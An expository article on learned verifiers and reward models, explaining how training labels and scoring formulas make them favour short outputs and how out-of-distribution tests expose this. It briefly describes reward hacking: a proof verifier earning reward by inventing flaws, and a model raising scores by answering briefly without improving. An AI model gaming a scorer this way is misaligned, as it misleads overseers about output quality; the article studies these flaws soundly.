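# Learned verifiers that prefer short outputs: how training data causes the bias and how out-of-distribution tests reveal it

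## What a learned verifier is and how it is trained

A learned verifier, or scorer, is a model that takes a task and a proposed output, such as a maths problem and a solution, and returns a number for how correct or how good the output is. It learns to do this from earlier outputs labelled by people or by an automatic check. A scorer used to select another model's outputs, or to train that model, is usually called a reward model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats "reward model" and "verifier model" as synonyms and defines both as a function $R_\theta$ from an input (the problem, the output and any extra context) to a real number, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. Engineers usually build a verifier from a large language model (LLM) by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with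 a small layer that produces a single score.

### Why use a model to score outputs

A learned verifier is unnecessary where an exact check is easy to run. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, is such a check, but Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that it cannot process every mathematical proof. Matching a final answer against an answer key covers many more problems, but Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *VerifyBench* that rule-based matching often rejects correct answers in an unexpected form.

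Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose have no exact check. Checking the final answer is not enough, because a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning and many theorems have no number at the end. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, generated candidate proofs with a language model, and had mathematicians grade a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. They then trained a verifier to predict the grade.

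Translations are hard to score because one sentence has many good renderings. Older metrics such as BLEU count the overlap between a translation and a human reference, and *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites evidence that such surface matching cannot measure the quality of modern systems. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) argue for a trained metric in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* because human raters, who can measure that quality, are too slow and expensive for a field where new models appear monthly. Google's MetricX-25 was trained on years of human ratings from the annual WMT translation competitions. Some are direct assessments from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts. Others follow MQM, a scheme in which professional translators mark each error, generally at one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so a lower total is better. The metric can score a translation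 with a human reference or, in what researchers call quality estimation, from the source text alone.

Software agents, which are language models that edit a code repository over many turns, look like an easier case, since programmers can run unit tests on the result. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, object that the available tests are often too specific, and sometimes unrelated to the bug at issue. A pass/fail result also cannot rank two attempts that both pass. Their scorer reads the full record of an agent's attempt and returns a number between 0 and 1 without running any code. (Its training labels still came from running tests, so whatever those tests got wrong went into the labels.)

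### The two common training objectives

Binary cross-entropy suits labels of the form correct/incorrect. Write $x$ for the task, $y$ for the output, $c$ for the label (1 if correct, 0 if not) and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the model's raw number $z$ into a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the output is correct. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

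$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,c \log r_\theta(x,y) + (1-c)\log\big(1 - r_\theta(x,y)\big)\big],$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training examples. For a correct output only the first term remains. A score of 0.9 then costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, describe this as the prevalent way to train verifiers for reasoning problems, on correct and incorrect solutions that a single fixed model has written.

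Often the data show only that one answer beat another, as when an annotator compares two chatbot replies. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the first output wins. Here the scores can be any real numbers. With $y^+$ for the preferred output and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

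If the preferred output scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are tied and 2.13 if the preferred output scores 2 points lower. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward models that learn from preference pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore may not mean the same thing as a score of 3 on another.

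The kind of label does not strictly determine the loss. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) pairs programs that pass their tests with programs that fail and trains on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) tries both losses on a code verifier, on the grounds that the verifier is used to rank solutions and the absolute score hardly matters. Graded labels also allow plain regression, which penalises the squared difference between the predicted and the human score.

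### What the losses leave open

In both formulas, the output $y$ appears only inside $r_\theta$, and neither has a term for the logic of a proof or the meaning of a sentence. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the raw score $z$ is $r_\theta - c$, the gap between score and label. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to $d$, the preferred output's score minus the other output's, is $\sigma(d) - 1$. Training uses these derivatives to update the parameters, so any feature of the text that helps reduce the loss can gain weight, whether or not it is related to correctness.

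Suppose half the solutions in a training set are correct, and 80% of the correct ones put a box around the final answer, while only 20% of the incorrect ones do. A verifier that ignores the solution does best by always outputting 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. One that looks only for the box, and outputs 0.8 with it and 0.2 without, lowers the loss to 0.50. If the same solutions form random correct/incorrect pairs, the box alone can lower the Bradley-Terry loss from 0.69 to 0.37. Following the mathematics would lower both losses further. But when two features predict the training labels equally well, the loss is the same whichever one the model uses, so which one it ends up using depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn. Length can also predict the labels, and scorers can come to favour short outputs or long ones as a result.

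Shao and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with their proof verifier, which writes an analysis of the proof before grading it. Training rewarded the verifier for grades close to the mathematicians' grades, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade while listing flaws that did not exist. They added a second model to grade the analysis and included its score in the reward. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's grades stayed the same. Checking grade accuracy alone would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

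### Whole outputs, single steps and prompted judges

The verifiers described so far, called outcome verifiers or outcome reward models, give one score to a complete output. A process verifier scores each step of a solution given the steps before it, so it can show where an argument goes wrong. It needs labels for steps, which are harder to obtain. Human annotators can supply them, or researchers can sample many continuations from a step and count how often these reach the right answer. The two methods measure different things, since a logically correct step does not always raise the chance of finishing correctly.

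Whether scoring each step is worth the extra labeling and computation depends on the use. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on competition mathematics in which a process verifier, choosing among 1,860 candidates per problem, found a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* rules out process verifiers because step labels are expensive and scoring every step takes many passes through the model. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes them as unstable and says they have shown no substantial advantage over outcome verifiers in reinforcement learning.

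A prompted judge is a general language model that is given the task and the output and asked whether the output is correct, with no further training. Trained verifiers can also write out a verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained language models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution was correct, in one version after writing out their reasoning, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. One of their examples is a word problem about two streaming services at 10 dollars each, with a 20% discount for the bundle. The proposed solution charges for only one service, so it finds a saving of 42 dollars instead of the correct 34. A conventional trained scorer gave this solution 0.999, while the reasoning version gave it 0.0015. This is a single example, picked to show the researchers' method at its best, but it illustrates how confident a scorer can be about a fluent wrong answer.

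A verifier is "learned", in the sense used here, if it was fitted to labels for the verification task. A prompted judge also has biases, but they come from the model's general training. In tests on about 4,000 university-level science questions with reference answers provided, Li and colleagues found that specialised trained verifiers reached the highest accuracy (96.48% for the best one in chemistry) but rejected more correct answers than general models did. The general models accepted a wider range of phrasings, at the risk of passing more wrong answers.

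### What the scores are for

Developers use verifier scores at three points, one of which is filtering training data. A model writes many solutions, the verifier scores them, and the high-scoring solutions become training examples for the next model.

People also use learned verifiers to choose an answer. In best-of-N, a model produces N candidates for the same task and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Using one of their reasoning verifiers this way, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of grade-school math problems that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4% without changing the model. The maximum possible share is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between that maximum and the share solved using the verifier the generation-verification gap.

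The last use is as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When Shum and colleagues added their verifier's score to the test result in a coding agent's reward, the agent resolved 54.8% of the issues in a standard benchmark, compared with 51.8% with the test result alone. Optimising heavily against an imperfect verifier also has side effects.

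### How researchers test a verifier

Verifiers are usually tested on held-out data, meaning labelled examples set aside before training. In a typical split, *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) used 97.5% of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, to train the verifier and 2.5% for validation. The same model wrote the candidate solutions for both sets. The validation questions are new to the verifier, but they come from the same source as the training questions, and their solutions reflect the same model's tendencies.

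An out-of-distribution test uses examples that come from a different source than the training data or were built differently. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, then tested them on held-out GSM8K questions and, as an out-of-distribution test, on the much harder MATH problems. A test can also be out-of-distribution when only the responses change. Liu and colleagues distinguish shifts in the responses, in the questions and in the whole subject area. They cite an experiment in which replacing certain words in the responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered it by about two points.

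Accuracy requires a cut-off above which a score counts as "correct", or else ready-made pairs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires neither. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect scorer gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Here are five outputs and two scorers:

| Output | Label | Scorer A | Scorer B |
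|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | correct | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | correct | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | incorrect | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | incorrect | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Three correct and two incorrect outputs make six correct-incorrect pairs. Scorer A ranks five of them correctly and misorders only outputs 3 and 4, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Scorer B correctly ranks only the two pairs that include output 1, so its AUROC is 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than random guessing. In best-of-5 selection, however, both scorers choose output 1, which is correct.

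The same thing happens with real verifiers. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved an agent's results by nearly the same amount when used for selection (4.7% and 4.5%). Their AUROC values differed by 0.095, and only the verifier with the higher AUROC gave stable reinforcement learning.

Some verifiers are trained on pairs of correct and incorrect outputs, which are also what AUROC counts. *HSRM* (2026) applies what amounts to the Bradley-Terry loss to every such pair of solutions to the same problem. But AUROC is often computed on outputs pooled from many problems, as Shum and colleagues do with 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks. Because the loss compares scores only within a problem, scores may not be comparable across problems, and a verifier that ranks perfectly within every problem can still get a mediocre pooled AUROC.

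## When a preference for short outputs is a bias

A scorer has a brevity bias if it tends to score a shorter output higher than a longer one of the same correctness and quality. Higher average scores for short outputs are not enough to show this bias, because the longer outputs may be worse. If they are, an unbiased scorer will also rate them lower, so a plot of score against length will slope down with or without the bias.

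If a training set has 500 short answers, 80% of them correct, and 500 long answers, 40% of them correct, then a rule that labels short answers correct and long ones incorrect is right 70% of the time. Labeling every answer correct would be right 60% of the time. Two-thirds of the correct answers are short, compared with a quarter of the incorrect ones. If we draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the correct one is shorter in 50% of draws, and both are short or both are long in another 42%. Counting those ties as half, the rule has an AUROC of about 0.71. A scorer that uses only length minimizes cross-entropy loss on this set by outputting 0.8 for short answers and 0.4 for long ones. Whether that scorer is making a mistake depends partly on how we define the bias.

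### Three definitions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, study metrics that score a translation without a reference. They define length bias at length $l$ as

$$\text{Bias}(\hat\theta, l) = \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta(x,y)] - \theta,$$

where $\hat\theta(x,y)$ is the score, $\theta$ is the true quality according to human assessment, and the average runs over all outputs of length $l$. A negative value means that the scorer underrates outputs of that length. If we put average correctness in place of $\theta$, the length-only scorer has no bias. Its short answers score 0.8 and 80% of them are correct, and its long answers match in the same way. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare only outputs that share one true quality. Among the correct answers alone, where $\theta = 1$, the bias is −0.2 for short answers and −0.6 for long ones. So a scorer can be perfectly calibrated at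 every length and still underrate correct long answers far more than correct short ones.

This definition also depends on how quality is measured. An MQM rating adds up penalties for errors, so a translation ten times as long with the same density of errors gets ten times the penalty. A metric that lowers its score in proportion is biased only if quality means errors per word rather than the total penalty. Zhang, Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiment by lengthening error-free translations, for which both measures are zero.

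In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ask only that length cause no difference in reward when correctness stays the same, so that wordiness alone cannot make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer. To test this, they have a language model write longer versions of correct maths answers, then count how often the reward model ranks each version above an incorrect answer. The length-only scorer does badly on this test because it gives a short correct answer the same score as an equally short incorrect one, and always ranks the longer rewrite below that incorrect answer.

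Their measurement is narrower than their stated aim. Suppose that correct answers always score at least 5 points above incorrect ones and that extra length lowers a score by 0.1. No incorrect answer outscores a correct one, so the count shows no bias, but a model trained on the scores would still gain 0.1 by writing less. That may be fair for a chatbot, because most readers would rather not read a page of padding around a simple sum, but it's a small error for a verifier whose score is supposed to mean "correct".

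Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, work with a regression instead. They choose a list of surface features $\Phi$, such as length and sycophancy, and find the linear combination of these features that best approximates the reward $\tilde R$ on a given set of data, which they call the audit distribution. The coefficients are

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi \tilde R],$$

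and the coefficient of length is the reward model's "linear reliance" on length. If length is the only feature apart from a constant, and we code long as 1 and short as 0, the coefficient is the average score of long answers minus that of short ones. For the length-only scorer this is −0.4.

This formula does not include correctness. A perfect scorer, which gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one, also averages 0.8 on the short answers and 0.4 on the long ones, so its coefficient is −0.4 too. The table also includes a scorer that is perfect except that it subtracts 0.2 when an answer hedges ("I think", "probably"). We assume that 10% of short answers and 50% of long ones hedge, whether or not they are correct, and that padding an answer adds no hedges.

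| Scorer | Average score minus true quality, correct answers only (short / long) | Change in score when a correct short answer is padded | Linear coefficient of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −0.2 / −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Perfect | 0 / 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Perfect, minus 0.2 for hedging | −0.02 / −0.10 | 0 | −0.48 |

All three definitions flag the length-only scorer, but they give different results for the other two. The regression flags the perfect scorer because length and correctness are linked in the data. If short and long answers were equally often correct, the perfect scorer's coefficient would be zero and the length-only scorer's would still be −0.4. Lamparth and colleagues state that the coefficient describes the reward model, the features and the data together, and they do not treat every reliance on a feature as a fault. They call a feature spurious only if the expected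 true reward, given the prompt and the other features, does not depend on it. In their view, length is often not spurious, because a longer response can be better for being more comprehensive.

The hedging scorer is biased under one of the other two definitions but not the other. It gives correct long answers lower scores than correct short ones, but length isn't the cause, so a correction for length would not address the source of the problem. Comparing natural outputs of equal quality shows which ones will get lower scores, but testing whether the scorer responds to length itself requires changing an output's length and leaving the rest alone.

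### The argument that length is evidence

A defender of the length-only scorer could argue as follows:

1. Length predicts correctness.
2. A good predictor uses all the evidence it has.
3. So a scorer that uses length is not making an error.

The first premise is true of the example by construction, and there is reason to expect it elsewhere, because a longer derivation has more steps that could go wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if every step has the same chance of an error, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. With a 5% chance per step, 60% of ten-step solutions contain no error, compared with 21% of thirty-step solutions.

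Human ratings of translations show a much weaker link between length and quality. In *Reducing Length Bias in Scoring Neural Machine Translation*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) correlated the length of translations with professional translators' scores for seven language pairs. Nearly all the correlations were negative but weak, ranging from −0.25 to 0.07. At −0.2, length accounts for about 4% of the variation in the scores.

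*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examines the opposite preference, for long outputs, and gives a reason to take length seriously. It divides the quality of a response into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which usually grows with length. When GPT-4 judged its own answers, it preferred detailed versions to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones. But when an answer was made longer by pasting it three times, which added no information, its win rate fell below 50%, so GPT-4 was evidently not judging by length alone. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was right to prefer the detailed answers, and Hu and colleagues recommend comparing answers of similar length.

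The second premise is harder to dispute, but it supports a length-only scorer less than it seems to, because a scorer can also use the answer's content. Suppose a content check passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, whatever their length. By Bayes' rule, a short answer that passes is correct with probability 0.97 and a long one with probability 0.86. If the check passes 99% of correct answers and 1% of incorrect ones, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.985. The gap due to length therefore shrinks from 0.4 with no check to 0.12 with the first check and 0.01 with the second. A predictor that used all the evidence would give length little weight once its content check was accurate, so a scorer that keeps the full gap of 0.4 gives too little weight to content, which is the better evidence.

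Even if the scorer can't assess the content any better and length is the best evidence it has, people still take a verifier's score as a judgement of each output. The example contains 200 correct long answers and 100 incorrect short ones, and the length-only scorer ranks the incorrect answer higher in all 20,000 possible pairs. A mathematician who wants to know whether a long proof is sound learns nothing from hearing that long proofs usually fail, since she could already see that it was long. Both premises can still be true, but the score doesn't measure what people want to know. The scorer does work for someone who only wants to know how many answers in the batch are correct, because its scores add up to 600, the correct total.

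In practice, the correlation between length and correctness may not hold where people use the scorer. If 60% of both the short and the long answers there are correct, preferring short ones does no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Any cue might fail on new data, but some are much safer than length. A false step invalidates any proof that depends on it, wherever the proof comes from, whereas the link between length and correctness depends on who wrote the answers and which questions they were answering.

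Training a model to get high scores from the length-only scorer can also change the lengths, because the model can learn to answer everything briefly. Suppose it does, and is still correct 60% of the time. The average score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 with no improvement in the answers, and since every answer now gets the same score, the scorer can no longer rank them. This can happen even if the correlation held perfectly when training began. It is also why Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the data used to measure a bias from the outputs a model produces after optimisation. A coefficient that is zero on the data generally isn't zero on the outputs.

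So the argument works for a forecaster who has no better evidence, draws answers from the same source as before and doesn't influence what comes next. Verifiers used to filter training data, choose among candidates or supply a reward rarely meet those conditions. Choosing among candidates raises a further difficulty, because the verifier is comparing answers to the same question.

### Across questions and within one question

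Length can predict correctness across a whole data set and predict the opposite among the answers to any one question. The usual cause is difficulty. Hard questions draw long answers and many wrong ones, so long answers look bad overall, even if the extra working helps on each question. Here are the same 1,000 answers again, now split between two questions with 500 answers each:

| | Short answers correct | Long answers correct |
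|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 380 of 400 (95%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Hard question | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Both questions | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

On each question, long answers are correct more often than short ones, by 5 percentage points. When the questions are pooled, as in the bottom row, short answers are correct more often by 40 points. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The rule "short means correct" still has an AUROC of 0.71 on the pooled answers, but its AUROC is 0.40 on the easy question and 0.48 on the hard one, both worse than guessing.

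Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same question, so only the rows for single questions matter. A short answer to the hard question is correct 20% of the time, compared with 24% for an answer picked at random and 25% for a long one. The scorer would therefore do worse than random selection here, even though the pattern it follows is in its training data. Filtering does compare across questions when a developer keeps the highest-scoring answers from all questions together. A length-only filter would keep mostly correct answers, but 80% of them would be answers to the easy question.

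The training objective determines which of the two patterns a scorer learns. Cross-entropy on single labelled answers trains it to use any feature that predicts correctness across the pool, so a scorer that couldn't tell the two questions apart would learn to prefer short answers here. Bradley-Terry training on pairs of answers to the same question would make a scorer prefer long ones.

The two measures also give different results for real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for chat models, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length, over five reward models, from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, however, the four strongest models gave lower rewards to longer responses after the correction,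 and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, the within-prompt correlations were positive for all five models. A pooled correlation near zero can therefore coexist with a clear preference for shorter or longer answers to the same prompt, although these correlations alone don't show which answers deserved higher rewards.

### Short outputs that win by arithmetic

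Some systems favour short outputs because of the formula that combines their scores, regardless of the training labels. A process verifier, for instance, must combine many step scores into one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are correct. If every step gets 0.98, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a thirty-step solution scores 0.55, so the longer solution scores lower only because it has more steps.

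In an appendix, Lightman and colleagues note that scoring a solution by the product of its step scores, rather than by the lowest one, creates "a slight bias against solutions with a larger number of steps". They used the product anyway, and it gave the 78.2% success rate on competition problems mentioned earlier. The minimum gave 77.6%, a difference of three problems out of 500. When they counted neutral steps (correct ones that make no progress) as bad, the minimum did slightly better than the product, by 77.8% to 77.4%. They call these differences minor. They don't report how long the selected solutions were, so the size of the length preference is unknown.

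Multiplying step scores can be right to favour solutions with fewer steps. If each step score is an accurate probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is exactly the probability that the whole solution is correct. For example, a thirty-step solution with a true probability of 0.98 per step fails 45% of the time. The bias comes from small errors in the step scores, which multiplication compounds. If the true probability per step is 0.99 and the verifier gives 0.98, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 instead of 0.90, and a thirty-step solution scores 0.55 instead of 0.74. Step scores that are slightly too high have the reverse effect and favour long solutions. Lightman and colleagues observed a slight tendency in this direction in their large verifier.

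Thirty steps is also long for the solutions these verifiers score. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) found that most solutions have fewer than 20 steps in two widely used data sets, one of them Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K. At 0.98 per step, the product over twenty steps is 0.67. The number of steps also depends partly on formatting, because the usual methods split solutions by simple rules, such as starting a new step at each line break. Breaking the same argument into more lines can therefore lower its product, even if the wording doesn't change.

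Machine translation has an older version of the problem. A translation system builds its output word by word and gives each word a probability, given the source sentence and the words so far. To choose among candidate translations it adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$s(\hat y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t}, x).$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so adding a word to a translation can only lower its total log probability or leave it unchanged. A complete ten-word translation that averages −0.40 per word totals −4.0. An eight-word version that leaves out part of the sentence and averages −0.45 per word totals −3.6, so it scores higher even though its words are less probable on average. Shi and colleagues describe how this problem gets worse in beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations at each stage. A wider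 beam finds more short candidates, and translation quality drops. The model that produces these scores was trained to predict the next word, without correctness labels, so it is not a learned verifier.

Dividing the sum by the number of words reverses the result in this example, with no retraining. Shi and colleagues instead estimate the average score at each length and subtract it, which worked about as well as the standard length adjustments. Their method assumes that true quality is independent of length, and they cite the weak correlations between length and human scores as evidence. But those correlations were calculated across whole data sets of different sentences. Among candidate translations of one sentence, a very short one has probably left something out. They estimated the effect of length both over the whole test set and over the candidates for a single sentence, but only the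 second estimate compares competing translations.

Changing the formula that combines step scores is also a quick way to diagnose the cause. If a process verifier stops favouring short solutions when it uses the average step score instead of the product, the multiplication caused the preference. If it still favours them, the step scores themselves are lower in longer solutions, either because of what the verifier learned or because later steps really are worse.

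## How training labels come to favour short outputs

A scorer can learn from its labels to prefer short outputs only if the short outputs in the training data have better labels than the long ones. This is usually true of data from language models that reason step by step. The difference has several causes, and more than one probably applies in most data sets.

### Wrong answers run longer

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long working before they answer. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) compares the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same problem. The study used 150 mathematics problems, 30 from each of five collections, and drew ten responses to each problem from each of two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It excluded problems that a model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. On the rest, wrong responses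 were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens (words or parts of words) for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. These gaps are large, given that the larger model's responses on AMC, one of the five collections, average 7,414 tokens.

One of their transcripts shows how a wrong answer can become long. A problem about two dog walkers asks for a value of x other than 0. The smaller model sets up an equation that gives x = 0, notes that the problem excludes this, and tries another reading of the question, which also gives 0. It then writes that it is getting confused and returns to the problem statement. A model that has found a valid answer doesn't have this reason to continue, but it may continue anyway. In another transcript, the same model solves an equation correctly, checks the solution, and then starts on a second method.

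In the dog-walking case the error causes the length, but length could also cause errors. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* that a model which has already solved a problem risks introducing new mistakes by going on. When they trained a model to prefer the shorter of its own responses, regardless of correctness, its responses became much shorter, mainly because the wrong ones did, and accuracy held up reasonably well. If length caused most of the errors, shortening the wrong responses should have corrected many of them and raised accuracy. So length looks more like a symptom of error than a cause, but the labels favour short responses in either case.

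Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found the same pattern in many more models, on six mathematics benchmarks. Longer responses were more likely to be wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. The link was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained on worked solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend response length as a practical way to spot failed attempts. A verifier trained on such data could learn to use length in the same way, even if no one intended it to.

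The pattern persists in newer models. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that wrong answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, tend to be longer than right ones on three data sets. It shows the length distributions but doesn't give an average gap. Training the model to stop sooner shortened both right and wrong answers, so the length that suggests an answer is wrong depends on which model wrote it.

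The very shortest responses can be less accurate than slightly longer ones. Su and colleagues drew ten responses per question from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, on GSM8K and on MATH, and ranked each set of ten by length. With one model on MATH, the shortest response was the most accurate. In the other three combinations of model and data set, accuracy peaked at the second-shortest response in two cases and the fourth-shortest in one, then fell as responses got longer. Even so, the shortest response was correct on more than 60% of questions in every combination. A scorer fitted to such data could learn that an answer can be too short, but it would still learn that shorter is better over most of the range of lengths.

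### Hard questions draw long answers

When a verifier trains on answers pooled from many problems, differences in difficulty can widen the gap. Su and colleagues give the average length of right and wrong responses over whole data sets:

| Model and data set | Correct responses (tokens) | Incorrect responses (tokens) | Correlation of length with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 667 | 842 | −0.16 |
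| R1-Distill, MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 | −0.72 |
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 | −0.53 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 | −0.68 |

R1-Distill is the smaller of the two models that Yi and colleagues tested, and DeepScaleR is R1-Distill with further reinforcement learning. The link is weak for R1-Distill on grade-school problems but strong on competition problems, so its strength depends on the questions as well as the model.

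Difficulty lengthens correct answers too. Su and colleagues looked at the MATH questions that DeepScaleR answered correctly all ten times. Its answers averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions that R1-Distill also always got right and 2,833 on those that R1-Distill got wrong at least once. Errors can't explain the extra length, since all of these DeepScaleR answers are correct. But length does not always rise with difficulty. On MATH questions that neither model ever solved, DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens, less than the 6,646 it averaged on questions that it solved at least once and R1-Distill never did.

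The link between difficulty and length also depends on the kind of task. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Qwen3-8B gets 93.6% of MATH-500 problems right with an average of 4,837 tokens. On the harder AIME competition, it gets 75.5% of the 2024 problems right with an average of 14,191 tokens, and 68.5% of the 2025 problems with 17,402. But on LongBench v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about long documents, it gets 39.7% right with an average of 2,980 tokens. Across all seven benchmarks in the paper, the correlation between accuracy and average length is 0.03. A verifier training set containing only mathematics would show a strong link between length and errors that a more varied set might hide.

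Training only on pairs of answers to the same question would remove the effect of difficulty, but not the gap that Yi and colleagues measured.

### Limits on tokens and steps

Developers set a maximum length for the responses they sample. When a response reaches this limit, generation stops, usually before the final answer. A program that compares final answers with an answer key then marks the response wrong, even if every step so far was right. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that responses near their limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. Lowering the limit reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions.

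These limits vary widely. Hochlehnert and colleagues list some models that developers tested with a limit of 32,768 tokens and others tested with about 3,000. Su and colleagues set the limit at 8,000. Yi and colleagues allowed 16,000 during evaluation but only 5,000 or 6,000 during training. A correct solution of 9,000 tokens would get the label "correct" under some of these limits and "incorrect" under others.

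Length limits also complicate the measurements above. The wrong answers to MATH problems in Su and colleagues' data average more than 6,000 tokens under a cap of 8,000, so many probably hit the cap. Neither they nor Yi and colleagues separate out responses that hit the limit. The best evidence that limits alone don't cause the pattern is that Hochlehnert and colleagues also found it among complete responses well below the maximum.

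A limit can nevertheless create a length cue by itself. Suppose 60% of solutions would be correct whatever their length, and 20% of solutions, whether correct or not, would run past the limit. Out of 1,000 solutions, the 200 that run past the limit all count as wrong, and the other 800 split into 480 correct and 320 wrong. A rule based only on whether a solution hit the limit has an AUROC of 0.69, close to the 0.71 of the length-only rule in the earlier example, where length did predict correctness.

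Software agents often have a step limit. An agent that reaches it leaves the code as it stands, and the unit tests will usually fail. Failed runs would probably be longer even without a limit, because an agent that has fixed the bug can submit its work and stop, while one that hasn't found the bug keeps opening files and retrying edits. Hard bugs also take more steps. Success rates should therefore fall as trajectories (the full records of agents' runs) get longer. Yi and colleagues cite some indirect support from a 2025 study by Cuadron and colleagues, in which agents that deliberated for longer succeeded less often, though deliberation is only one part of a trajectory. The scorer built by Shum and colleagues reads the whole trajectory, so it could pick up any of these patterns.

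### Wording and format

Surface features other than length can also track labels. The dog-walking transcript is full of "Wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". Some successful transcripts contain the same words, including the one with the correctly solved equation, so a single "Wait" is weak evidence of failure. But a stuck model can keep producing them. Yi and colleagues show an extreme case, in which a response with a 16,000-token budget has broken down into "Wait" mixed with sentence fragments. A scorer that learned to mark down these words would indirectly penalise long responses, like the hedging scorer described earlier.

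*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automatic way to find such features. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a given text. For instance, one program checks whether the second sentence of a pair is more than 1.5 times as long as the first. Statistical tests then keep the patterns whose association with a label in one part of the data also appears in another part. An odds ratio measures the strength of this association. In the earlier example with 500 short and 500 long answers, the odds of being correct were 4 to 1 for short answers and 2 to 3 for long ones, which gives an odds ratio of 6.

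Ravuru and Srivastava applied this method to RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests reward models on chosen and rejected answers in six subsets:

| Subset | Surface features that went with the label |
|---|---|
| Focus | Length and formatting, on the rejected side |
| Safety | Refusal wording, above all apologetic refusals (odds ratio 161) |
| Ties | Length (odds ratio 2.0) |
| Math | A teacherly opening phrase |
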